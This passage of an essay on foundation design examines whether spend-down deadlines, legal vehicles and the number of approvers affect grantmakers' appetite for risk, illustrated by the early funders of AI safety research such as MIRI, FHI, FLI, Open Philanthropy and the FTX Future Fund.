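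A foundation that plans to close can spend more each year than a perpetual one with the same assets. *Perpetuity or Spend-Down* (Ostrower 2016) describes how John Hunting, founder of the Beldon Fund, an environmental foundation, increased its assets from $10 million to over $100 million in 1998 and announced that it would spend everything in ten years. At a 5% return, $100 million supports a budget of about $13 million a year for ten years, which a perpetual foundation would need about $260 million to match. Beldon's trustees and staff thought spending down gave them the influence of a much larger funder, and grantees agreed.

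A foundation that puts off its spending must later raise its payout sharply. If it has 20 years left and pays out only its 5% return for the first ten, it will still have its whole endowment and must then raise its payout to 13% to spend it all in time. *Limited Life Foundations* (Ostrower 2009) quotes the executive director of one closing foundation as saying that its payout was staying only a little above 5% with several years left. More than half of the people Ostrower interviewed had done no planning for closure.

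Perpetual foundations that avoid risky grants still take risks with their investments. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that between 1991 and 2016, shares and alternatives such as hedge funds rose from about half of foundations' investments to nearly 80%. When interest rates fell, foundations bought riskier assets, apparently so that they could keep paying out 5% without shrinking the endowment. Trustees may accept more risk in investments than in grants because the foundation keeps the profit from a successful investment, while the benefits of a successful grant go to other people. Foundations with a closing date have to become more careful investors, since they may not have time to recover from a crash. One told Ostrower that it had to invest like a 65-year-old grandmother, "even though our grants were edgy".

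### Bolder or more careful near the end

A foundation that is about to close has little future reputation to protect and no endowment to preserve. It also has to give the money away, so a program officer with an ambitious idea competes with other grants, not with the wish to save. *A Date Certain* (Loh and Buteau, 2017) reports that the chief executive of the Stupski Foundation, which planned to close in about 2026, saw its spend-down as a chance to "inject something big into the field fast". The Robina Foundation found that its closing date helped it recruit former heads of the Ford and Robert Wood Johnson foundations to its board.

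A closing date can also make a foundation more cautious. One of Ostrower's interviewees said that a foundation with no second chance chooses more carefully. Many donors close their foundations because they want to see results in their lifetime, which may lead them to avoid slow research. Beldon pulled back from its early grants on global warming because it doubted that it could achieve much in ten years, and another foundation stayed out of a field for the same reason. A risky project that needs fifteen years is a poor fit for a foundation that will close in ten, unless someone else will take it over.

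Concern for grantees also discourages closing foundations from making risky grants. Loh and Buteau interviewed leaders of 11 funders that were closing, and most wanted their grantees to survive without them. AVI CHAI, which funded Jewish education, stopped making one-off grants and entering new fields, and chose which grantees to keep supporting partly by whether they could manage after it closed. The Andrea and Charles Bronfman Philanthropies stopped taking on new grantees four years before closing. Both policies favour organisations that already have other supporters over new, unusual groups with only one funder.

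Closing foundations may also struggle to spend the money well. The Fund for Democratic Communities, in North Carolina, missed its spending targets for four years because it could not find enough good uses for the money. One of Ostrower's interviewees admitted that pressure to spend had led to some poor grants. Ostrower also found signs that closing foundations favor large, established institutions, which can absorb a large gift.

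Staff at a spend-down foundation know that their jobs will end, which gives them the same mixed incentives as a Hewlett program officer near the end of an eight-year term. AVI CHAI offered an early pension to staff who stayed until the last day, and nobody who qualified had left. The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which paid for Loh and Buteau's study and took part in it, began looking for people who would enthusiastically manage grants that others had chosen. This is a sensible way to finish a programme, but it leaves new staff little room to discover anything.

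### Four foundations that chose to close

The Aaron Diamond Foundation is a favourite example of a bold spend-down. After its founder, a New York property developer, died in 1984, his widow, Irene Diamond, led the foundation. It spent more than $200 million in about ten years and closed at the end of 1996. During the AIDS epidemic it created a research centre and chose David Ho, a scientist still in his thirties, as its director. Ho and his colleagues helped show that a combination of drugs could control HIV. The short horizon let the foundation spend heavily while the need was greatest. But Irene Diamond was also a determined leader who did not have to win over a cautious establishment, so she might have backed Ho even without a closing date.

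John M. Olin, whose company made chemicals and ammunition, wanted his foundation to close within about a generation because he feared that later trustees would abandon his belief in free markets. It closed in 2005, 23 years after his death. It paid for programmes in law and economics at leading universities and was an early supporter of the Federalist Society, a group of conservative lawyers. These were slow investments, and nobody could have proved their value after three years. The closing date probably helped by keeping the money with people who shared Olin's convictions. It can't have created much urgency, since the foundation had decades to work with.

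Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, made its final grants in 2016. According to Plinth's *Funding & Funder Behaviour*, a Duke University evaluation found that the spend-down allowed Atlantic to make larger, more concentrated grants than similar perpetual foundations and to take more risks. This is the most direct claim that a closing date encourages risk, but it concerns one foundation whose founder was alive and strongly committed to giving in his lifetime.

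The Gates Foundation will be a much larger test. It plans to spend more than $200 billion over 20 years and close on 31 December 2045, according to Axios' *Bill Gates will give away "virtually all" his wealth* (2025). It had previously planned to close within 20 years of Gates's death, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation, the World's Biggest Philanthropy, Announces Plans to Shutter* notes. Under the new plan it would spend about $10 billion a year, compared with an average of about $4 billion a year over its first 25 years.

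In an interview relayed by RBC-Ukraine's *Bill Gates announces 2045 closure of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* (2025), Gates says he is not saving the money for "some weird legacy thing". The foundation cites urgency and opportunity as its reasons, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years to accelerate progress* (2025). Its goals include reducing deaths from infectious disease and lifting millions out of poverty. It could pursue these with proven vaccines or with research that will probably fail, so the size of the budget does not show how much risk it will take.

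Diamond, Olin and Atlantic show that a foundation can be bold while spending down, but they don't establish that the closing date made it bold. People remember these three partly because their grants were striking, and hardly anyone writes about the foundations that spent their last millions on new hospital wings. All three founders, or the people closest to them, also had strong views about what the money was for, which may explain the boldness.

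### Comparing limited-life and perpetual foundations

Ostrower made the main comparison between limited-life and perpetual foundations, using a 2003 survey of 850 private foundations with staff. Of these, 70 planned to close and 650 planned to last forever. The two groups differed in surprisingly few ways. Limited-life foundations were no more likely to make long-term grants, and their grantmaking goals were similar. A foundation's size was a much better predictor of its practices than whether it planned to close.

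The differences that did appear were mixed. Limited-life foundations were more likely than perpetual ones to often give unrestricted support (46% compared with 36%), but less likely to seriously consider unsolicited applications (42% compared with 59%), which makes it harder for unknown applicants to reach them. Living donors may explain part of the gap in unsolicited applications. Half of the limited-life foundations had a living donor, compared with 21% of the perpetual ones, and foundations with living donors fund fewer unsolicited proposals.

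The survey did not ask how often grants failed, and it included few limited-life foundations, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in boldness. For instance, 33% of limited-life foundations rated themselves excellent at using their resources for greater impact, compared with 23% of perpetual ones, but that gap could be due to chance. Atlantic paid for Ostrower's 2009 report and might have hoped for different findings.

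In interviews with people from 22 limited-life foundations, more than a third said that the plan to close had no influence on them. A couple said it encouraged innovation, and one said the opposite. In the Johnson Center's *Time-Limited Foundations*, by contrast, chief executives in a discussion group said that an end date influences everything. But people who join a group about closing foundations have probably thought about closure more than most. The executives may also have meant staffing and investments more than the choice of grants.

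Supporters of perpetual foundations argue that these funders are bold too. The Center for Effective Philanthropy says they supply patient, risk-tolerant capital for problems that take decades to solve. Buchanan, its president, adds that long-established foundations have used their standing to resist government overreach, though he acknowledges that the foundations he praises are the Center's clients and that several fund it. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, and no study seems to have measured whether a closing date leads to riskier grants.

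### Good Ventures' lifetime horizon

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz intend Good Ventures to spend down within their lifetimes. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes their goal as giving away the vast majority of their wealth without leaving an endowment. A lifetime horizon creates little urgency when the donors are young. Tuna and Moskovitz were then about 30, and with fifty years to go and a 5% return, they could have paid out 5.5% a year, hardly more than the 5% a perpetual foundation could pay out at the same return.

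Their advisers recommended giving at most 5% of the available capital a year while they were still learning and hiring. They expected giving to peak later, when they could investigate more grants. According to Open Philanthropy, annual giving was approaching the level needed to spend everything in time by 2024.

GiveWell also set a minimum standard for grants. A grant should normally look much better than giving the same money directly to some of the world's poorest people, although early grants in an unfamiliar field could fall below this standard. GiveWell expected that donors would be able to give very large sums directly at any time in the next couple of decades, so a funder about to close could give its remaining money this way instead of rushing to make poor grants.

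The 5% rule made little difference to Tuna and Moskovitz because most of the money was still their personal wealth. Donors who keep their money outside a foundation also avoid the other restrictions on foundations, some of which directly affect unusual grants.

### Which recipients cost a foundation extra

A private foundation can most easily give to a US public charity, such as a university. The foundation checks the charity's tax status, sends the money and lists the grant on its tax return. Grants to other recipients carry extra duties, and a foundation that neglects them may owe the 20% tax on unlawful grants described earlier.

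When a foundation gives to an organisation that is not a public charity, such as a company or many foreign groups, it usually has to exercise "expenditure responsibility". It must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement that restricts the money to a charitable purpose, collect reports on the spending, and report the grant to the IRS. This adds proportionally more to the cost of small experiments. If the work takes $10,000 of staff and lawyers' time, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 million grant but 20% to the cost of a $50,000 one. A new group can often avoid these requirements by finding a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money on its behalf, usually for a fee.

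A foundation that wants to pay individuals to study, travel or do research generally needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure in advance. The approval covers the procedure rather than each recipient, so a foundation with an annual fellowship competition needs it only once. But a program officer who wants to fund one promising, unemployed researcher may have to go through the whole process for a single grant. The procedure must also be objective and non-discriminatory, which is hard to reconcile with choosing someone on a hunch because the officer has known them for years.

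A private foundation can't earmark grants for lobbying or support candidates for office. It can pay for nonpartisan policy research and give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. Many trustees find these distinctions hard to follow, and a nervous board may avoid policy work altogether.

The law also restricts how foundations invest. Binfarè and Zimmerschied list limits on speculative investments, a ban on dealings with insiders and a general limit of 20% on holdings of a company's voting stock. A foundation may still invest in a risky start-up if the investment's main purpose is charitable rather than financial, but it will probably want a lawyer's opinion first.

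All these rules make unusual recipients and activities harder to fund, but none of them applies to a project merely because it will probably fail. A foundation could give $1 million to a university laboratory for research with a 1% chance of success and face no extra paperwork. The law may therefore help explain why foundations avoid unincorporated groups, individuals and political work, but not why they avoid university research that is unlikely to succeed.

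### Donor-advised funds and limited liability companies

A donor can avoid some of these rules by using a different legal form. One is a donor-advised fund, whose money legally belongs to the charity that hosts it. Another is a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary business that its owners can use for giving. The owners get a tax deduction only for what the LLC passes on to charities, not for the money they put into it.

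| | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum payout | About 5% a year | None | None |
| Grants to companies | Expenditure responsibility | Expenditure responsibility, by the host charity | No special rule |
| Grants to individuals | IRS approves the procedure first | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Lobbying | No earmarked grants | Limited, and the host may refuse | Allowed |
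| Election campaigns | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed within campaign law |
| Public record of grants | Every grant | The host's grants, without the donors' names | None required |

A donor-advised fund therefore gives donors less freedom than people often assume. It spares them the paperwork and the 5% rule, but it can pay an individual researcher only through a university or another charity. The host must also approve each grant, though hosts seldom refuse a lawful grant to a charity.

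Critics complain that donors leave money sitting in donor-advised funds. Collins and colleagues calculate that four of the largest hosts held $6.84 for every dollar they paid out by 2025. That is a payout of about 15%, nearly three times the 5% minimum for private foundations, but many individual accounts may still be idle. Binfarè and Zimmerschied cite a Michigan study in which 35% of accounts made no grant in 2020. Private foundations can also meet their minimum by giving to a donor-advised fund, and they gave nearly $3 billion this way between 2010 and 2020.

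Open Philanthropy made grants through several legal vehicles. Toner explains that its earliest grants usually came from Good Ventures, but that from mid-2015 most came from a dedicated donor-advised fund. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosted the fund, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Toner gives no reason for the change, so it is not evidence that the foundation rules had been blocking grants. The move would have made little difference to Open Philanthropy's ability to fund ordinary charities.

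In June 2017 Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell and became an LLC. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that forming a private foundation would have made contributions to its running costs tax-deductible, but would also have limited the time staff could spend investigating or recommending some opportunities outside ordinary charities. Such a limit can narrow a funder's search before anyone has proposed a grant.

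Karnofsky wanted to keep able to fund projects like two that Open Philanthropy had already recommended: an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and support for a housing advocacy group whose donors could not claim a tax deduction. He could also imagine recommending money for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. The LLC would employ the staff, while a donor-advised fund, Good Ventures or another body made the payments. This let Open Philanthropy choose a project first and then find a legal way to pay for it.

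Open Philanthropy seldom needed the extra freedom of an LLC. Karnofsky wrote that its recommendations had overwhelmingly gone to ordinary charities, and he expected this to continue. The LLC mattered for the small share of funding that went to companies and political work. Any private foundation could have made most of Open Philanthropy's long-shot grants.

### What the public can no longer see

A journalist can check what a private foundation says about its giving against its public tax return. The host of a donor-advised fund also files a public return, but it omits the donors' names. An LLC does not have to publish any such return.

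When Open Philanthropy became an LLC, it stopped filing the forms that nonprofits file, although the charities that made the grants still filed theirs. It promised to remain open and continued to publish a database of grants, but outsiders now depended on its choice to publish. The database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, partly so that Open Philanthropy does not take undue credit for their giving. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. A researcher who used the database to judge how much risk Open Philanthropy took would miss most of the grants it recommended to those donors.

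## How the early AI safety funders were set up

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In the 2000s the subject had no academic home and few recognised experts, and it dealt with machines that nobody could yet build. As late as August 2015, its two best-known institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, each had a budget of only about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). If living donors and few approvals make bold grants possible, the field's early funders should have had both.

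### Donors who had nobody to persuade

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the EA Forum, its founders were Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, the institute named Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn as its two biggest endorsers. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total contributions of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn personally. The Thiel Foundation is a private foundation, the same legal form that Ford and Hewlett use, so that form did not prevent it from funding MIRI.

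Tallinn had looked for reasons not to give to the institute, which says he spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area asking people for a good rebuttal of its ideas and found none. In May 2011 he discussed the institute by phone with Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, and they published an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky asked the sort of questions a careful program officer would. He saw few technical credentials or accomplishments, and he thought a group with real insight into AI should be able to sell something useful along the way, such as translation software.

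Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the institute's research output. But he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and said that someone with a terminal disease does not ask whether the cure has other uses. Having programmed for most of his life, he could vouch that the staff were very intelligent. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the institute's concepts would apply to what actually happened. Tallinn could decide without a board, which might reasonably have voted no after hearing this conversation.

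### James Martin's gift to Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had met Martin and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues for three years. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear discipline, and that FHI had none of these.

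The Independent reported at the time that most of Martin's money went into an endowment meant to provide about £3 million a year for research in perpetuity. That is about 4% of £70 million, an ordinary payout for a fund meant to last forever. FHI, one of the strangest institutes in academia, therefore started with money from a perpetual endowment. But Martin was alive, took a special interest in FHI and argued for it on his visits to Oxford.

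Martin, however, had paid for a few unusual people to think about large questions, not for work on AI safety in particular. FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement in its first years. AI became a major focus only after Bostrom began a book on extinction risks in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

FHI was not entirely free to choose its research topics or staff. Sandberg says that in the early years staff had to write papers that other academics would recognise as respectable, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire. A university makes a strange project look respectable, but it also adds approvals that donors cannot remove, and FHI still needed those approvals after it had richer donors. Staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant into their account, and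 in 2020 FHI could not expand a Covid forecasting project because university procedures made it too hard to accept the money on offer. The university froze FHI's hiring late that year, and the institute closed in 2024. University staff blamed FHI's carelessness with the rules, and some former members partly agreed.

### Elon Musk's money and a panel of experts

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group that Tallinn had helped to found. According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre on extinction risks, Musk was already one of its advisers and had just attended FLI's conference on AI in Puerto Rico. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* says he gave the money after seeing leading AI researchers sign an open letter that called for safety research.

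Musk left the choice of projects to expert reviewers and a panel. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported. The reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals, and the panel then chose 37, about one in eight of the original applicants. Although the donor was unusual, the selection process was much like that of a government research agency.

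Although he answered to no board, he did attach one rigid condition. Open Philanthropy explains that FLI had to spend $6 million of the gift evenly over three years, or $2 million a year. If every winning project had lasted two years, the panel could have spent only $4 million of it. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 without this restriction, which let the panel fund shorter projects. It also persuaded some applicants to spread their work over more years.

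### Funds that choose on donors' behalf

Open Philanthropy put more people between the donor and the grantee. Karnofsky said in a talk transcribed by GiveWell (2017) that program officers suggested every grant and that he and Cari Tuna gave final approval, although neither was an expert in the fields they funded. The 50/40/10 rule let officers make a few grants without convincing Karnofsky and Tuna.

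The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run its S-process since 2019, mostly with Tallinn's money. MIRI lists $3,372,000 from the fund, about twice what Tallinn gave in his own name.

The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 inside a public charity. Anyone could donate, and no single donor dominated. Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, chose its grants alone at first. A committee took over in late 2018, and its members voted on one another's proposals.

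The FTX Future Fund launched last, in February 2022. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, mainly Sam Bankman-Fried, provided the money, and Beckstead ran the fund. Its small staff made some grants themselves and left others to regrantors.

The table compares these funders, describing Open Philanthropy as it was in 2016 and 2017. The last column lists the sources for each row.

| Funder | Who decided | Approvals needed | Time horizon | Legal vehicle | What it published | Sources |
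|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel and Tallinn | The donor | One | None stated | Thiel's foundation, Tallinn's own money | Little, though MIRI lists the totals | Karnofsky and Tallinn for Tallinn's decision, MIRI for the rest |
| James Martin | Martin, with the university | At least two | Three years for FHI, perpetual for the wider gift | University endowment | The gift and its purpose | Ough for decisions and FHI's term, The Independent for the rest |
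| Elon Musk and FLI | Expert panel | Two rounds of review | Three years | Gift to a nonprofit that made the grants | Every winner, with a summary | Open Philanthropy for the terms, Future of Life Institute for the winners |
| Open Philanthropy | Program officer, Karnofsky and Tuna | Three for most grants | The donors' lifetimes | Mostly a donor-advised fund | Almost every grant, some at length | GiveWell for decisions, Wiblin and Harris for horizon, Toner for the rest |
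| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders, then the donor | One keen recommender and the donor | One round at a time | Gifts by the donors it advises | Recipients and amounts | The fund's announcements |
| Long-Term Future Fund, from late 2018 | Committee | A vote of the members | As donations arrived | Fund inside a public charity | Grants, many with long explanations | The fund's reports |
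| FTX Future Fund | Staff or a regrantor | One or two | Up to $1 billion planned for the first year | Part of the FTX Foundation | Most grants, in a line or two | The fund's reports |

The funders in the table had few structural features in common. Some needed one approval, while others used panels or committees. Their horizons ranged from a few months to forever, though none had a closing date. All of them depended on living donors, and nearly all on just one or two rich people. The exception was the Long-Term Future Fund, which depended on many smaller donors.

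Adding decision-makers made the Long-Term Future Fund more adventurous. When Beckstead decided alone, he gave nearly all the money to four established organisations. The committee's first big round, in April 2019, had 23 grants, many of them to individuals. One grant, of $28,000, paid for copies of a *Harry Potter* fan novel about rational thinking to give to winners of mathematics competitions. The fund probably changed because the committee had more time to look at unfamiliar applicants than Beckstead, who had another full-time job.

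### A grant to people the reviewers did not admire

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI is the best documented of the early risky grants, because Open Philanthropy published its doubts along with its reasons. MIRI submitted five recent pieces of work for review. Four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight outside academics took part. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and staff and advisers then discussed it for a whole day.

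The advisers rated the work poorly, judging that all five pieces together amounted to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method today's systems use. Staff also thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

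A program officer at an ordinary foundation could have rejected the applicants at that point. They had weak reviews and no place in mainstream academia, many scientists found their premise silly, and funding them might embarrass the foundation. An officer who still believed in them would have had to explain to a president and a board why the foundation had paid for expert advice and then ignored it.

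Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 anyway, partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence, though any applicant could make the same argument. Staff also credited MIRI with drawing attention, as early as 2001, to the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI systems goals that match human values. They hoped the grant would bring more researchers into the field and wanted to compensate MIRI for its time on the review.

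The $500,000 grant was still cautious. Staff had considered giving six times as much, $1.5 million a year for two years. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, though MIRI (2016) called it the largest in its history. Open Philanthropy then recommended $3.75 million over three years. Its write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), says that a large grant in 2016 might have signalled too strong an endorsement, so even a funder known for tolerating failure was considering its reputation.

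### No precedent, and no organisation

Much of the money from Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant to FLI eventually went to respectable recipients at universities. But nobody had run a formal grant competition in AI safety before, and FLI was run entirely by volunteers, which Open Philanthropy called somewhat risky. FLI's description of the first-round proposals also led Open Philanthropy to expect more very strong ones than it found. Open Philanthropy noted that an organisation asking for money has a reason to present its work favourably.

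During the first competition, Open Philanthropy sent staff to read applications and attend the panel's meeting, and promised at least $1 million before the panel had chosen the winners. An ordinary foundation might have waited to see how the competition went. Open Philanthropy admitted that the research might be useless, but regarded that risk as part of working in such a new field. It also wanted good applicants to leave with a favourable impression of the subject, a benefit that most foundations would find hard to describe in a progress report.

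AI Impacts, a project that studied how AI might develop, was barely an organisation. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. FHI's grant was smaller than the $10,000 cost of expenditure responsibility in the earlier example. Open Philanthropy later gave AI Impacts $100,000 over two years through MIRI, a charity, as a discretionary grant made by Dewey.

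MIRI likewise chose the recipients of a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, which paid programmers who wanted to switch careers to AI safety a stipend for three to six months while they studied. Having a charity choose the recipients avoided the rules on foundation grants to individuals, but Open Philanthropy had to trust a group whose research it had found unconvincing two or three years earlier.

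### Whether structure explains the bets

In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's freedom put it in a special position to work on threats to humanity's future. But he had much the same freedom when he was turning the subject down.

Karnofsky first encountered the argument for AI risk in 2007. GiveWell (2010) told readers that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and in 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. By then he was working with Tuna and Moskovitz, who had billions to give away and few people to consult. They made no grants for AI safety until 2015. They made few large grants of any kind in those years, so the delay alone doesn't settle the reason for it, but Karnofsky's own account explains it by what he believed rather than by what the donors would allow.

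In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky explains that he had taken the lack of support from AI experts as a sign that they had strong objections. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and came to think that most of their colleagues were simply not interested. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but Stuart Russell, one of the best known, agreed that there was a real problem. The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 settled the matter for him. He concluded that there had been no experts to wait for, because no established field had the relevant expertise.

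Karnofsky and Musk both committed money after the same conference, once respected scientists had begun to take AI safety seriously. Thiel and Tallinn had committed money years earlier, without waiting for this. All four could fund almost anything, or advised people who could, so that freedom cannot explain the difference in timing.

Most donors with the same freedom never funded AI safety. If just 1% of America's 120,000 private foundations had a living donor in charge and hardly any staff, that would be 1,200 foundations. Perhaps ten large donors supported AI safety before 2016, and not all were American. The 33 adventurous foundations in the Nonprofit Quarterly study took their risks on projects such as a shelter for homeless children.

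A funder's structure still matters, because it determines how many people have to accept the argument for a grant. Suppose that in 2011 one person in ten who studied the argument for AI risk would have accepted it. A donor acting alone would have had a 10% chance of making a grant. If an officer and two senior people all had to accept the argument independently, the chance would have been 0.1%. With a fourth person it would have been 0.01%, compared with 66% for the good conventional projects in the earlier example.

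People learn of arguments from their friends rather than reaching their beliefs independently, and the early funders had many friends in common. Beckstead was commenting on GiveWell's 2010 blog post about the Singularity Institute long before he investigated the 2016 grant to MIRI, ran the Long-Term Future Fund and led the FTX Future Fund. Dewey had been a researcher at FHI and then helped to run FLI's competition before Open Philanthropy hired him, according to a later Open Philanthropy review. Christiano had worked with MIRI, so Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff to limit the conflict of interest.

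These connections could make up for missing credentials, since a funder who has argued with a researcher for years does not need to see a degree. They also made the funders less independent of one another than they might appear. An applicant rejected by one funder could try another, which is an advantage of having several, but the same person might be involved in both decisions. Donors who recently made their fortunes in software are also more likely to be alive and to know people who worry about AI. Some of the apparent effect of having a living donor may therefore be due to the donor's location near San Francisco.

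### When established foundations came in

The Leverhulme Trust's early AI grant is hard to explain by the funder's structure alone. The trust is a British charity dating from 1925, funded by the fortune of a soap manufacturer who died that year, so it had no living donor. In December 2015, after a competition among universities, it awarded Cambridge £10 million (about $15 million) over ten years for a centre on the future of intelligence. This was more than Musk had given, and it came only five months after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant.

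Leverhulme also helped to pay for Russell's new centre at Berkeley in 2016, alongside $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, as Inside Philanthropy reports in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The centre studies how to make AI systems act in line with human values, which is close to what MIRI had been writing about since 2001. An old foundation like Leverhulme could accept this strange premise once it had eminent people to put in charge. Russell was a leading AI professor, and the Cambridge centre's first director held one of the university's best-known chairs in philosophy.

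Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett and Leverhulme are not among MIRI's listed contributors, although the list leaves out donors who did not want recognition. Out of caution, established foundations seem to have avoided odd recipients for longer than they avoided AI safety itself.

Other large foundations mostly began funding AI work because of different questions. In January 2017 a group of donors started the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million, to be spent largely through Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It supported work on questions such as whether automated decisions treat people fairly and who is accountable for them. The endowed foundations in the group were cautious even about this work, with Knight giving $5 million and Hewlett $1 million. The other $21 million came from the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, the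 LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta.

In 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 ten foundations, many of them from the first group, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering democracy, education, work, culture and security. If the members shared the cost equally, each would pay $10 million a year, which the largest could easily afford.

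By then, AI was much easier for outsiders to understand. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT, governments had set up institutes to test AI models, and trustees could read about the technology in the newspaper. These foundations also chose questions that were easier to check. An outsider can test whether a hiring program rejects more women than men, but nobody in 2005 could test whether AI that hadn't been built yet would be dangerous.

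The foundations entered when the subject was already prominent, and most of them funded the parts of it that were easiest to explain. This does not prove that they were timid. A trustee who sincerely thinks that unfair software matters more than a hypothetical catastrophe would be right to fund work on unfair software, whatever its risks.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund removed more of the usual checks than any other large funder in the field. By the end of June 2022, four months after it opened, it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, or more than two a day. Regrantors accounted for 168 of them. Another 69 came from an open call that drew about 1,700 applications, and the staff found the remaining 25. Open Philanthropy, which started as GiveWell Labs, had taken about four years from that start to give $100 million in a single year.

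On 10 November 2022 the fund's whole team resigned. FTX could not return its customers' deposits, and it filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking billions of dollars of customers' money, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Grantees lost money they had already planned to use. Some had left jobs or hired staff because of promises made only a few months earlier. Those who had received money risked having to return it, because American bankruptcy law often lets creditors recover gifts that a company made in the two years before it failed. The charity group that housed the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to repay about $27 million it had received from FTX. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply for help, but it could not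 replace all of it.

Slower grantmaking would not have prevented the fraud. If four trustees had studied every application for six months, they would still have been giving away money that belonged to FTX's customers. The missing checks were on the donor. FTX had no effective board and kept such poor accounts that the executive who took it over had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Experienced investors had missed these problems, so a small grantmaking team might have missed them even if it had looked.

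Speed made the damage larger. A fund that had spent its first year hiring staff and choosing subjects, as Open Philanthropy did, would have made fewer promises by November, and fewer people would have rearranged their lives. The regrantors could judge a young researcher's talent but not whether the money behind the grant was real.

An endowed foundation has its money before it promises any to grantees. It can also sell shares the donor has given it and keep the proceeds, even if the donor's business later fails. The Future Fund relied instead on the current wealth of one young company, FTX. A separate endowment would have protected grantees if FTX had only lost value, but not if customers had a claim to stolen money. Protecting grantees from such claims would have required someone to ask the donor for audited accounts, as foundations routinely ask of their grantees.

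## What growth and new donors do to risk tolerance

The FTX Future Fund collapsed too early to show whether a bold funder stays bold. Thomas Scanlon, who served on the Public Welfare Foundation's board for forty years, twelve of them as chair, concluded that his foundation had not stayed bold. Nonprofit Quarterly published his farewell memo to the other trustees as *Notes on the Limitations of Strategic Philanthropy* (Scanlon, 2013).

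Charles Marsh started the foundation in 1947 and wanted it to have no paid staff. Ten years later, 89 unpaid agents around the world were giving its money to people in need. The foundation eventually hired staff but stayed open to unknown applicants. It funded the first hospice in the United States. In 1991 it gave the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation its first grant. That group helped start the landmine campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

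In 2007 the managers told the board that the foundation suffered from "scatteration", meaning too many projects in too many fields. The managers wanted to set precise objectives and ask applicants how they would meet them. The foundation came to prohibit unsolicited ideas in its guidelines, and it ended its international work and its support for direct services to poor people. Scanlon could find no record of the board deciding to end that support.

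Scanlon quotes the managers' explanation that the foundation lacked the expertise on the ground to judge applicants in other countries. He replies that it had pioneered many international programmes without that expertise. But he chose his dozen successes from more than 4,500 organisations that the foundation had funded, and they do not show how many of the others wasted the money. He also accepts that the foundation had spread itself too thinly, but thinks the managers went too far.

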